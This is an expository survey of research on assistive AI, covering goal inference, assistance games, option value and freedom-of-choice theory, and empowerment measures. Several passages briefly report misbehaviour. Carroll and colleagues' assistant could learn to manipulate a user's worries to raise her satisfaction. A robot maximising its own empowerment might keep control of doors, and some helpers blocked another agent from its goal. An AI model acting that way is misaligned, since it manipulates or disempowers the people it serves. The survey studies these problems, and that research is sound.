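# Can general measures such as option value stand in for knowing what people want?

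## Helping someone whose goals are unknown

Assistive AI covers robots and programs that act alongside a person to make that person's task easier. The main difficulty is that the assistant rarely knows the person's goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates doors A to D and a person who wants to get through door C. The robot watches the person, wrongly guesses that the goal is B, and helps with that instead. A second robot doesn't guess the goal, but works out which doors would give the person more places to go, and opens B and C. Door A is too small for the person, and D leads to the same place as C, so opening those two would add nothing. The person can now get through C, even though the second robot never learns that this was the goal. The question is whether such help can replace knowledge of what people want or only supplement it.

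Researchers describe such cases in terms from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act for reward. A *state* is a situation the world can be in, which here means where the person stands and which doors are open. An *action* is a choice available in a state, such as opening B, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A *reward function* gives states or actions a numerical score that represents what someone wants. Someone who wants room C might have a reward function worth 1 in that room and 0 elsewhere. A *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, reaching the room in ten steps is worth about 35% as much as reaching it now. An agent that has the person's reward function can search for the policy with the highest total discounted reward, but the robot at the doors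 doesn't have that function.

### Inferring the goal

The usual approach is *goal inference*, in which the robot estimates what the person wants from what they do or say, then helps with that. The robot assigns a probability to each candidate goal and uses a model of how people act on their goals. This model is usually noisy rationality, which assumes that people are more likely to take better actions. The probability of action a in state s under goal θ is proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a; θ)), where Q is the discounted reward the person can expect after the action and β sets how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 they act at random. After each move, the robot uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the goals that made the move likely. Suppose the person is equally likely to be heading for room B or room C, and their first step is twice as likely if they are heading for B. The robot then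 gives B a probability of two thirds.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that passive watching has limits. A robot that sees someone look for coffee every morning should learn to help that person get coffee, not to seek coffee for itself. And a person who knows that the robot is learning may do better to teach it than to simply do the task. They therefore proposed what the field now calls an *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot act in the same world, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward at every step. That reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human sees. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it learns. Its objective is always to maximize the human's reward, so learning changes only its estimate of that reward.

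Their example with office supplies shows why teaching matters. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either fifty of each or ninety of one kind. A human with θ = 0.48 very slightly prefers staples and, working alone, would make two of them. A robot that starts with all values of θ equally likely, and assumes the human made what they valued most, would then estimate θ at 0.25 and make ninety staples, worth 46.8. If the human instead made one of each, the robot would infer indifference and make fifty of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the human 0.04 in the first round but gains them 3.2 in the second.

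Assistance games take a lot of computation to solve exactly, and early experiments had around ten candidate goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the method to about 10^400 candidate goals, so the approach is not inherently limited to a short list.

### Where inference goes wrong

A long list can still leave out the right goal. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a person who pushes a robot arm because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of possible goals doesn't include distance to the table. Bayes' rule spreads all the probability over the listed goals, so the robot treats the push as evidence for one of them even though none is right. They propose estimating β together with the goal. If the person looks random under every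 candidate goal, the robot should conclude that it does not understand the push and give it less weight. They concede that this gets harder as the list grows, because a rich enough list contains a goal that explains almost any single push.

Sometimes the robot fails even with the true goal on its list. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a block-building game in which a person wants one of two shapes, and one block already sits on top of another. For the shape the person wants, the only correct next move is to place a block at the side. For the other shape, side and top are equally good. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely under the true goal, and a robot that gave that goal probability b raises it to 2b/(1 + b). If b was 1/4, the result is only 0.4, so the robot finishes the wrong shape. Placing a block on top would have misled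 it further, so when b is below 1/3, the person cannot stop it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for this class of games, the robot can avoid this failure by reading moves as deliberate signals.

People also make mistakes and cannot weigh unlimited options, which economists call *bounded rationality*. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a person who sees only a few steps ahead and so walks to a nearby reward, unaware of a better one further away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. In those simulations, the robot's wrong model of the person did far more damage than the irrationality itself.

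*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a tiny error in the model of a person can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. The proof uses a contrived case in which the person's bias falls on exactly the actions that the robot observes. The paper also proves that, under a smoothness condition that many natural biases satisfy, the expected squared error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so a more accurate model of the person improves the inference. Preferences are harder to infer when people are still learning a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that if an observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice fades with practice, it can generally identify the preferred action in each state but not how the other actions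 rank.

People's goals also change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who for health reasons tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow, and the assistant can also change what she wants. If it is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an assistant should aim for when goals change. Each either rewarded influence that the person might not want or made the assistant so cautious that it often did nothing.

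Language-model assistants can at least ask what the user wants. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) examined 16,596 sessions from a deployed agent platform. Among the sessions on which their two judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user wanted and what the user had conveyed. They also built simulated tasks in which users miscommunicate and change their minds without saying so. In online retail tasks, agents succeeded 50% of the time when they never asked, 68% when they simply asked, and 72% with the best method. In web shopping tasks, the total gain was smaller, from 53% to 58%. The quality of the answers matters too. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), answers to a model's questions sometimes greatly improved its guesses about a person's hidden goals, but the answers came from another language model, which got some of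 them wrong.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who can predict everything a person will do in every state still cannot tell what the person wants. To do so, the observer would have to split the person's policy into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. For any reward function, some planner would produce the same policy. For example, someone who walks to door C may want C and plan well, but could also dread it and plan terribly.

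The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and found absurd splits among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing at all, and the planner outputs the observed behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person gets reward for exactly the actions they take, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward.
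- The person gets a penalty for exactly the actions they take, and the planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

A worse case reverses both halves of the true pair, so that the goals are the opposite of what the person really wants and the planner pursues the opposite of the goals it receives. This pair produces identical behaviour, and its program is barely longer. An assistant that settled on this reading would work directly against the person.

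Physicists can also divide the same events into laws and starting conditions in many ways, but they manage because they mostly need the combined prediction. An assistant needs the reward by itself, because it will pursue that reward by means the person never used. Program length depends on the programming language, so the theorems need a language in which reversing a sign or finding a maximum takes little code. It remains a conjecture that the sensible split is longer than the absurd ones. The evidence is that human biases are intricate and that people disagree, across cultures and even with themselves, about what counts as rational. The reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that behaviour and simplicity alone cannot rule out the absurd readings. Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises *normative assumptions*. People evidently share some, since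 they often agree about what a third person wants. An assistant can therefore infer goals, but only if it starts with the right assumptions.

The same ambiguity appears in a much simpler setting. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who chooses repeatedly among what are in effect slot machines and misperceives some of the results. If the user mistakes one loss in five for a win, a machine that pays half the time seems to pay 60% of the time. The user then behaves exactly like an accurate person at a machine that pays 60%, and no method that sees only actions can do better than guessing which of the two it is watching. An observer that can interfere may do better by forcing a run of losses. An unbiased user then gives up on the machine, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts bad news about a favourite, keeps playing. This works for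 errors that depend on what the user already believes, but can fail for a fixed misperception. It also requires the assistant to deliberately make things go wrong for the user.

### Help that suits nearly any goal

Some researchers therefore propose assistants that don't guess the person's goal and instead do what would be useful for nearly all the goals the person might have. Such an assistant pursues a *general measure*, an objective it can compute without knowing the particular goal (also called "task-agnostic" or "goal-agnostic"). An agent that is merely unsure of the goal may also keep options open, without such a measure built in. The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) requires only that the person takes actions in the environment, with no account of why. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming by having the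 assistant fill in predictable code and leave the design decisions to the programmer. Heitzig and Potham go furthest in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), with the working hypothesis that a completely goal-agnostic approach is enough to make AI systems both safe and useful. Du and colleagues are more cautious, having found that inferring the goal worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct.

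A robot that doesn't know the person's goal still has to rely on assumptions. The robot at the doors has to know that A is too small, that C and D lead to the same place, and how far ahead to look. Heitzig and Potham also need a model of how people would act on each goal they might have. Such facts about the world and people in general may be easier to learn than one person's wishes, but errors in them will mislead the robot as surely as a bad list of goals would.

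Four measures recur in this work. *Empowerment* is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow, so it is high where different actions reliably lead to different outcomes. *Reachability* is whether, and how quickly, an agent can get from one state to another. An agent that preserves it avoids actions it cannot undo. *Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of other, auxiliary goals. *Information gain* is the expected reduction in uncertainty, in bits, from an action.

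Whether a measure helps the person depends partly on whose options it counts. The robot that opens B and C raises the person's empowerment, but a robot trying to raise its own empowerment might prefer to keep control of the doors. Heitzig and Potham observe that reachability and AUP measure what an agent's actions rule out from the agent's own point of view. By these measures, a robot that can unlock a door at any time loses little by locking it, even though the person behind the door is stuck. Information gain, as defined here, concerns what the agent knows, and it helps the person only if the agent uses that knowledge.

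It matters just as much whether the agent maximises the measure or only protects it. Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the robot's reward, so the robot looks for ways to give the person more options. Reachability and AUP usually enter as penalties instead. The agent has a task, and it loses reward as its effects depart from a *baseline*, such as what would have happened had it done nothing. With that baseline and no task, the safest policy is to do nothing. The agent is therefore useful only because of its task, and whoever sets the task already knows something about what people want. A measure that the agent maximises gives it a reason to help without being given a task. This makes it the more serious candidate for replacing knowledge of goals, but the agent will also pursue whatever the measure gets wrong.

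## Option value and the preferences behind it

Empowerment, reachability and AUP all treat open options as worth having. Since the 1960s, economists have studied when this is true and how much the options are worth. *Option value* is the extra value of keeping a choice open until people know more about what they will want.

### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked how to decide about developing land when the benefits are uncertain and development is permanent. An owner who keeps a valley wild can still build on it later, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

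Suppose development pays 10 in each of two periods. Keeping the land wild pays nothing now, and in the second period the wilderness proves to be worth either 40 or 0, with equal odds. Leaving out discounting, the owner can expect the following:

- Developing now gives 10 + 10 = 20.
- Keeping the land wild without learning anything more also gives 20. In the second period the owner has to choose blind, and wilderness worth 20 on average beats development worth 10.
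- Keeping it wild and learning its value before the second choice gives 25. The owner keeps wilderness worth 40 but develops if it is worth 0, and the average of 40 and 10 is 25.

The option is therefore worth 5, the gain from learning while the land is still wild. Economists call this *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. "Quasi" distinguishes it from an older notion of option value that depends on people's dislike of risk. The owner in this example is neutral about risk and compares only averages.

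The 5 depends on the chance that someone will want the wilderness. If nobody could come to want it, its later value would certainly be 0, so there would be nothing to learn by waiting. The option would be worth nothing, and an owner who waited would lose 10.

An option can have a large value and still not be worth keeping, so the owner also needs to know what waiting would give up. If development paid 12 in each period, learning would be worth 6, because it raises the value of waiting from 20 to 26. But developing now would give 24, so waiting would be better by only 2. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that two traditions use the same term for these different quantities. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if the land stays wild, here 6, while the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's theory of investment is the net value of preservation,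 here 2. If development paid 16, the value of learning would rise to 8, but the owner should develop at once, because that would give 32 and waiting would give 28.

### Flexibility as a sum over tastes

The owner of the land is unsure about only one number. A person's future tastes can vary in many more ways, and in 1979 the economist David Kreps proved a theorem about people who want flexibility for that reason. He considered someone who first chooses a *menu*, meaning a set of options, and later picks one option from it. His axioms concern only how this person ranks menus:

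- The person can compare any two menus, and the comparisons are consistent: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
- If adding certain options to a menu brings no gain, adding them still brings no gain after the menu has grown in other ways.

By the third axiom, a commuter who has a train and gains nothing from a bus will still gain nothing from the bus after acquiring a bicycle. Kreps proved that, when the number of options is finite, a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when it follows the formula

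V(A) = Σₛ maxₓ U(x, s),

where x ranges over the options in menu A and s over a finite list of possible future tastes. For each taste, the person finds the best item on the menu, and then adds up the results.

Someone booking a restaurant at noon may not know what they will feel like eating that evening. Under one possible taste, fish is worth 3 and steak 1. Under the other, fish is worth 0 and steak 2. A menu's score is the value of its best dish under each taste, added together. A restaurant that serves only fish scores 3 + 0 = 3, and one that serves only steak scores 1 + 2 = 3. One that serves both scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the second dish adds 2. Adding a burnt steak that is worse than the ordinary one under both tastes would not raise the score. With only one possible taste, the score is the value of the best dish, and there is no reason to pay for a longer menu.

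The axioms don't mention tastes, but anyone whose ranking satisfies them behaves as if they had a list of possible tastes and valued each menu by it. The theorem does not fully determine the list, because only the product of a taste's probability and its stakes affects the ranking. A taste with probability ½ and a value of 6 has the same effect as one with probability ¾ and a value of 4, since both products are 3. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) made the list essentially unique by enriching the set of things people choose between. Ahn and Sarver separated the probabilities from the stakes by adding data on what the person finally picks, assuming that people correctly foresee their own choices.

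An outsider choosing a menu for someone else therefore needs to know either what tastes that person might have or how that person ranks menus. This is much less than knowing what the person will want that evening, but it is still knowledge of what they might want.

### Counting options without tastes

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank menus by the freedom of choice they offer, without any information about preferences. They proposed three axioms:

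- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, does not change which offers more freedom.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks menus by their number of options. Take options a, b, c and d. By the first axiom, {a} ties with {c}, so adding b to both makes {a, b} tie with {b, c}. Likewise, {b} ties with {d}, so adding c to both makes {b, c} tie with {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} ties with {c, d}, and similar steps show that any two menus of equal size tie. The second axiom then ranks larger menus above smaller ones. In the simplest case, empowerment also depends only on a count, because it is the logarithm of the number of outcomes a person can reliably bring about.

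Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms one at a time to find out which of them requires ranking menus by their number of options. If a second option may leave freedom unchanged, the only new ranking allowed is one that treats all menus as equal. If adding the same option to two menus may also turn a strict ranking into a tie, the ranking can stop counting at some number, so that a fourth option, for example, adds no freedom. None of these rankings depends on what the options are, because the first axiom treats any single option as interchangeable with any other.

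Amartya Sen objected to measuring freedom by counting options because, by that measure, three dreadful options give as much freedom as three excellent ones. He also gave the example of a buyer who has an offer of a good car and then gets an offer of a similar car with a defective gearbox. The second offer doubles the number of options but doesn't let the buyer do any better.

Sen still thought that options can matter even when nobody takes them. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) compares someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both go without food, but only the first could have eaten. If the food disappeared, the person fasting would lose something, even without intending to eat. Sen therefore proposed describing a choice together with its alternatives, so that choosing x from menu S is a different outcome from choosing x from a smaller menu T. This gives unchosen options value, but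 that value may depend on what the person wants, since someone who fasts may care about being able to eat food but not about being able to eat gravel.

Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that valuing choice for its own sake, whatever the options, leads to a contradiction. Suppose you can buy insurance, go without, or get the same insurance free. Reasonable people may disagree about whether to buy or go without, but they all prefer free insurance to both. If choice has value of its own, being able to buy or go without offers better freedom of choice than having to buy. Adding free insurance to those two options cannot make that freedom worse. But once free insurance is available, the other two options add nothing of value, so all three together offer no better freedom than free insurance alone. So being forced to take free insurance offers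 better freedom of choice than being forced to buy it. Yet neither situation offers any choice, so the two should be equal in freedom of choice.

Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice is valuable only for what it leads to. Giving up any of the steps removes the contradiction, and the philosopher Thomas Hurka rejects one of them by holding that even clearly worse options add to the value of choice. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, who had proved a similar result, attribute the contradiction to an ambiguity: people sometimes value a menu because it can satisfy many reasonable preferences, and sometimes because it lets them make a significant choice. Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns when one considers the two kinds of value together. If one keeps only the first kind, the value of a menu depends on preferences again, forced free insurance is better than forced purchase, and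 the contradiction disappears.

### Which options should count

One way to improve the count is to weight options by their diversity, so that for a commuter a red bus and a blue bus count as one option, while a bus and a train count as two. Other versions measure how different the options are. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, since any two things differ in countless ways. The colour of the bus doesn't matter to most commuters, but it does to someone who wants to photograph a red one. Measuring diversity doesn't resolve Sen's objection either, because a choice among three very different illnesses would still count as diverse.

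The alternative is to use preferences, but only those a reasonable person might have in the situation. A simple version counts the options that at least one reasonable person would pick from the menu. This leaves out the car with the defective gearbox, but it gives the wrong result in the insurance case. A menu of buying insurance or going without it scores 2. Adding free insurance lowers the score to 1, because every reasonable person would then pick the free insurance.

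Foster avoids this by comparing menus under one possible taste at a time. One menu offers at least as much as another if its best item is at least as good as the other's under every taste the person might have. This often leaves two menus unranked, such as fish alone and steak alone when the person might turn out to prefer either. To rank all menus, Foster counts every option, on the menu or not, that a menu matches or beats under all the possible tastes. Free insurance alone then scores 3, and the choice between buying and going without scores 2.

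The result depends on which tastes the list includes. With a single known taste, Foster's count favours the menu with the best item. It becomes Pattanaik and Xu's plain count if the list includes every logically possible ordering of the options. Kenneth Arrow's 1995 version gives each taste a probability and averages the value of the best item. Foster notes that this too can reduce to the plain count if all orderings are possible and equally likely. Suppose three options are worth 3, 2 and 1 in an unknown order. A single option is then worth 2 on average, any two are worth 2⅔, and all three are worth 3, so only the number of options matters.

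Pattanaik and Xu meant the count of options to measure freedom itself, not its usefulness. But an agent that uses the count to help people in effect assumes that a person is as likely to prefer a defective gearbox as a sound one. Almost nobody wants a defective gearbox, so the agent could do better while knowing little about the individual. A shorter list of reasonable tastes can still leave out an unusual wish that a particular person has. Goal inference fails in the same way when the right goal is missing from its list.

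The philosopher John Rawls instead looked for goods that people want whatever else they want, such as basic liberties, income and wealth. More of these *primary goods* would help with nearly any plan of life. Sen agreed that they are useful but pointed out that people differ in what they can do with them. Someone with a high metabolic rate needs more food, and so more income, to be equally well nourished. A bicycle doesn't help someone get around if a disability prevents them from riding it. Sen proposed measuring what people can do and be, and accepted that someone would then have to judge how much each ability matters.

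### Wanting fewer options

Under Kreps's second axiom, an extra option can never make a menu worse. The usual defence is that the person can ignore the extra option. Foster points out that this defence depends on who makes the final choice. If an enemy picks from your menu, extra options can only hurt you, and if the pick is random, adding a poor option lowers your average result. People who do not trust their own later choices are in a similar position.

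Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self‐Control*, built a theory for such people. Each option x has a value u(x) by the person's considered judgement and a temptation value v(x). A menu A is worth

U(A) = maxₓ [u(x) + v(x)] − maxᵧ v(y),

where x and y both range over the options in A. The first term picks the option that the person will choose, given both judgement and temptation. The second subtracts the pull of the most tempting option available, so resisting it has a cost.

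If salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and cake has u = 4 and v = 5, then salad alone is worth 10 and cake alone is worth 4. With both on the menu, the person chooses salad, since 10 is greater than 4 + 5, but the effort of resisting cake reduces the menu's value to 10 − 5 = 5. If the temptation of cake rises to 8, the person chooses cake, and the menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as cake alone. In both cases, the person would pay to have cake taken off the menu, even though they would not have eaten it in the first case.

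Gul and Pesendorfer replace Kreps's second axiom with *set betweenness*, under which the combination of two menus is no better than the better menu and no worse than the worse one. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that this is too restrictive. A dieter who wants to eat only broccoli may not know whether they will crave cake or crisps that evening. Adding cake to the menu does harm on some evenings and adding crisps on others, so adding both can be worse than adding either one alone, which set betweenness rules out.

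Dekel and colleagues' 2001 theory allows for both flexibility and commitment. It keeps Kreps's sum over possible tastes but lets some of them have a minus sign. Adding an option raises the menu's value if it satisfies a taste with a plus sign better than anything else on the menu, and lowers the value if it does so for a taste with a minus sign. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula has one taste with each sign. To know whether adding cake would help someone, an outsider has to know whether that person endorses the wish for cake or would rather not have that wish, which can't be learned from the number or diversity of the options.

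The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about people who deliberately bind their future selves. The classic case is Homer's Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. A sailor who untied him would give him more options when he had asked in advance to have fewer. Alice did the same as Ulysses when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food.

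Schelling also showed that someone with perfect self-control can gain by giving up options. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 20 for a house and the seller would accept anything above 10. If the buyer can prove that they can no longer pay more than 12, the seller does better to take 12 than to lose the sale. The buyer saves money by giving up the option to pay more. This works only if the seller can see this limit and has not already irrevocably committed to a higher price. In Kreps's setting the person chooses alone, so having an extra option cannot hurt them in this way.

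Gerald Dworkin (1982), in *Is More Choice Better Than Less?*, argues against the idea that people can simply ignore an option they do not want. According to notes from a Pomona College course, one of his cases is prenatal testing for conditions such as Down's syndrome. Where abortion is legal, the tests turn having a child with such a condition into something closer to a choice. Parents who would have had the child anyway must now make a decision, and other people may hold them responsible for it. Dworkin's argument does not depend on long menus being confusing, which is the subject of later experiments on choice overload.

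Sen's way of describing options fits this case. Having the child when no test existed is a different outcome from having the child after turning down a test, so the test replaces an old option as well as adding a new one. Some parents will be glad of the test, and others would have preferred never to have to choose whether to take it.

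## Empowerment as a goal for assistants

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a score that any animal or robot could use to tell better situations from worse ones, whatever its body or task. They noticed that quite different goods all give their holder more options. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more to choose from. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that, other things being equal, having more moves available is better.

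Counting available actions is too crude, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used information theory to measure how much difference an agent's actions reliably make.

### Measuring control in bits

The uncertainty of an outcome S is its *entropy*, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where the sum runs over all possible outcomes s. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one. *Mutual information* is the amount by which this uncertainty falls, on average, when one learns which action A the agent took:

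I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Suppose someone presses one of four buttons at random, and one of four lamps comes on.

- If each button lights its own lamp, knowing the button removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information is 2 bits.
- If every button lights the same lamp, there was no uncertainty to remove, so it is 0.
- If every button lights a lamp at random, knowing the button doesn't help, and it is again 0. The lamps vary as much as in the first case, but the person has no control over them.

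Unreliable control gives an intermediate value. If each of two buttons lights the right one of two lamps 90% of the time, the mutual information between button and lamp is about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1.

These figures assume that the person presses all the buttons equally often. Someone who always pressed the same one would convey no information, even though they could have pressed another. Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so it takes the highest value over all ways of choosing actions:

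E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current state, A is a sequence of n actions, and S′ is the state after the last action. The choice of actions that gives the maximum is used only to calculate the score, and nobody has to act that way.

If each sequence has only one possible result, H(S′ | A) is 0 and empowerment is the highest possible entropy of the results. With k distinct results, that is log₂ k bits, which the agent reaches by making them all equally likely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, describe a maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Over two steps, it can choose from 25 sequences. These lead to 13 different squares in open space (3.7 bits) but only 6 in a corner (2.6 bits). An agent with walls on all four sides has an empowerment of 0.

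When the results of actions are uncertain, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can be used to search for the maximum. It starts by making all action sequences equally likely, then repeatedly shifts probability towards those whose results differ most from the average. This is impractical with many states or long sequences, so most work on assistance uses approximations. The number of steps considered also matters, since a door ten steps away adds nothing to an agent's empowerment over five steps.

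Klyubin and colleagues measured the effects of an agent's actions at its own sensors, so control that the agent cannot perceive did not count. Researchers working on assistance usually measure effects on the state of the world instead. Both versions count control whether or not it is useful. Klyubin and colleagues point out that if an animal living in darkness can make a flash and see it, the flash adds to its empowerment even if it serves no purpose.

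### Easier versions

*Effective empowerment* uses the person's actual behaviour instead of the best possible choice of actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines it as the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the person's action at time t and s⁺ is a state drawn at random from the future, with nearer states more likely. An assistant can estimate this from records of what people do, without working out everything they could have done.

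Ordinary and effective empowerment can differ greatly. A person whose every move is predictable has no effective empowerment, however many options they have. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a paper about harm to bystanders, describes two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. It says that agent has more effective empowerment even if the agent chooses not to leave. This is right for ordinary empowerment, but under the formula above, a key that someone is certain never to use adds nothing to effective empowerment. Effective empowerment therefore depends partly on what people want, because that affects which options they use.

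Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, used three simpler measures of another agent's choice:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the agent can reach in n steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the agent's state after n steps, given how it usually behaves.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of its next action.

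If each action always has the same result in a given state, entropic choice equals the information that the agent's usual actions carry about where it ends up. Otherwise, it overestimates that information because it includes uncertainty that the agent does not control. For example, a person blown by the wind to one of four places at random has four reachable states and 2 bits of entropic choice, but no empowerment. However, a helper can estimate these measures by watching the agent, whereas calculating empowerment requires a simulator and a list of the agent's possible actions.

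### Giving the options to someone else

An agent that maximises its own empowerment looks after itself, since a dead or trapped agent controls nothing. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that robots should also consider the empowerment of the people around them. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws required robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves. Salge and Polani pursued similar aims using versions of empowerment, which a robot could apply without understanding human language or conventions. Their evidence came from small proof-of-principle scenarios.

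Du and colleagues then compared this kind of help with goal inference and tested a version of it on people. In their first experiment, a simulated person on a grid tries to walk straight to a goal square, but heavy blocks stand in the way. A robot can push the blocks but cannot see the goal. To calculate the person's empowerment, it samples 1,000 possible futures and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct arrangements of person and blocks among them. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

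| Robot's method | Person boxed in at the centre | Person boxed in at a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, one of them right | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 55% (3.3) | 92% (4.51) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Empowerment | 100% (4.8) | 100% (5.24) |
| Robot that knows the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.1) |

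Goal inference failed when the robot pushed a block onto the goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the robot no new information, and neither moved again. A robot that raised the person's empowerment would have pushed the block away. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining goal inference with empowerment.

Empowerment suits this task unusually well. Every goal is a square and the person only needs to get out, so opening up more squares is nearly always the right way to help. But at the centre, the person took almost twice as many steps with the empowerment robot as with one that had a short, correct list of goals.

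In the second experiment, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A program called the copilot could override their controls. It received data on the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not on the flags. Each participant played 50 rounds with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one whose training reward included a bonus for empowerment. The average landing rate was 17% with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one trained with the bonus.

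This is good evidence that the bonus helped, but it doesn't show that a copilot can do without knowledge of the goal. Both copilots also received a reward during training for landing between the flags. The bonus had a weight of only 0.001, and at much higher weights the copilot tended to hover. True empowerment would have taken too long to compute, so the bonus instead measured how widely the end points varied among ten random flights simulated from the copilot's current position.

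Participants rated the copilot with the bonus higher for making parts of the task easier, at 6.4 out of 7 against 5.55 for the copilot without it. They also rated it higher for leaving them enough control, at 4.7 against 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. In earlier tests with simulated pilots, the bonus raised the landing rate from 8.5% to 30.7% for a pilot who often pressed the wrong control, but made no real difference for one who reacted late.

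### Learning to help by watching

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained helpers that did not need a simulator. In one of their grid worlds, an agent wants an apple behind a door that opens only while the helper stands on a switch. A helper that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there. In another, the apple lay in a dead end and the agent needed no help. Helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the agent would have fewer places to go once inside, while those that looked further ahead kept out of the way. Results for the method of Du and colleagues also depended on how far ahead it looked. It opened the door when it looked 3 steps ahead but not 1 or 12, and blocked the dead end at 3 and 12 but not at 1. Salge and colleagues had warned that an agent maximising its own empowerment will not seek out a goal that leaves it with few options, and in the dead end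 the same problem led helpers to keep another agent from its goal.

In larger games, the helpers maximised immediate choice. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, these helpers did about as well as helpers trained on the other agent's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected an agent from its pursuers better than helpers trained on that agent's reward did. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this was because choice changes at every step, while the agent is rarely caught, which gives helpers trained on its reward few events to learn from.

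These helpers also had indirect information about the goal. The researchers had trained the other agent to collect apples or escape, and they used its policy to calculate how much immediate choice it had. In the foraging game, the agent's next move was hard to predict when it could approach several apples, and easy to predict when it was waiting for help with one. The measure of choice therefore partly measured the agent's access to apples.

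### Estimating empowerment by contrast

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* extends the approach to settings with too many states to count. Its method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), estimates effective empowerment by learning how much a person's action helps to predict what happens later:

1. The person and the assistant act together, and the program records the states and both agents' actions.
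2. From each record, it takes a state, the actions in that state and a later state from the same run.
3. Three neural networks turn these into lists of numbers. One network receives the current state and both actions, another receives the current state and only the assistant's action, and the last receives the later state.
4. Training adjusts the networks so that the lists for a current state and its true later state match closely, while those for later states from other runs match poorly. This is *contrastive learning*.
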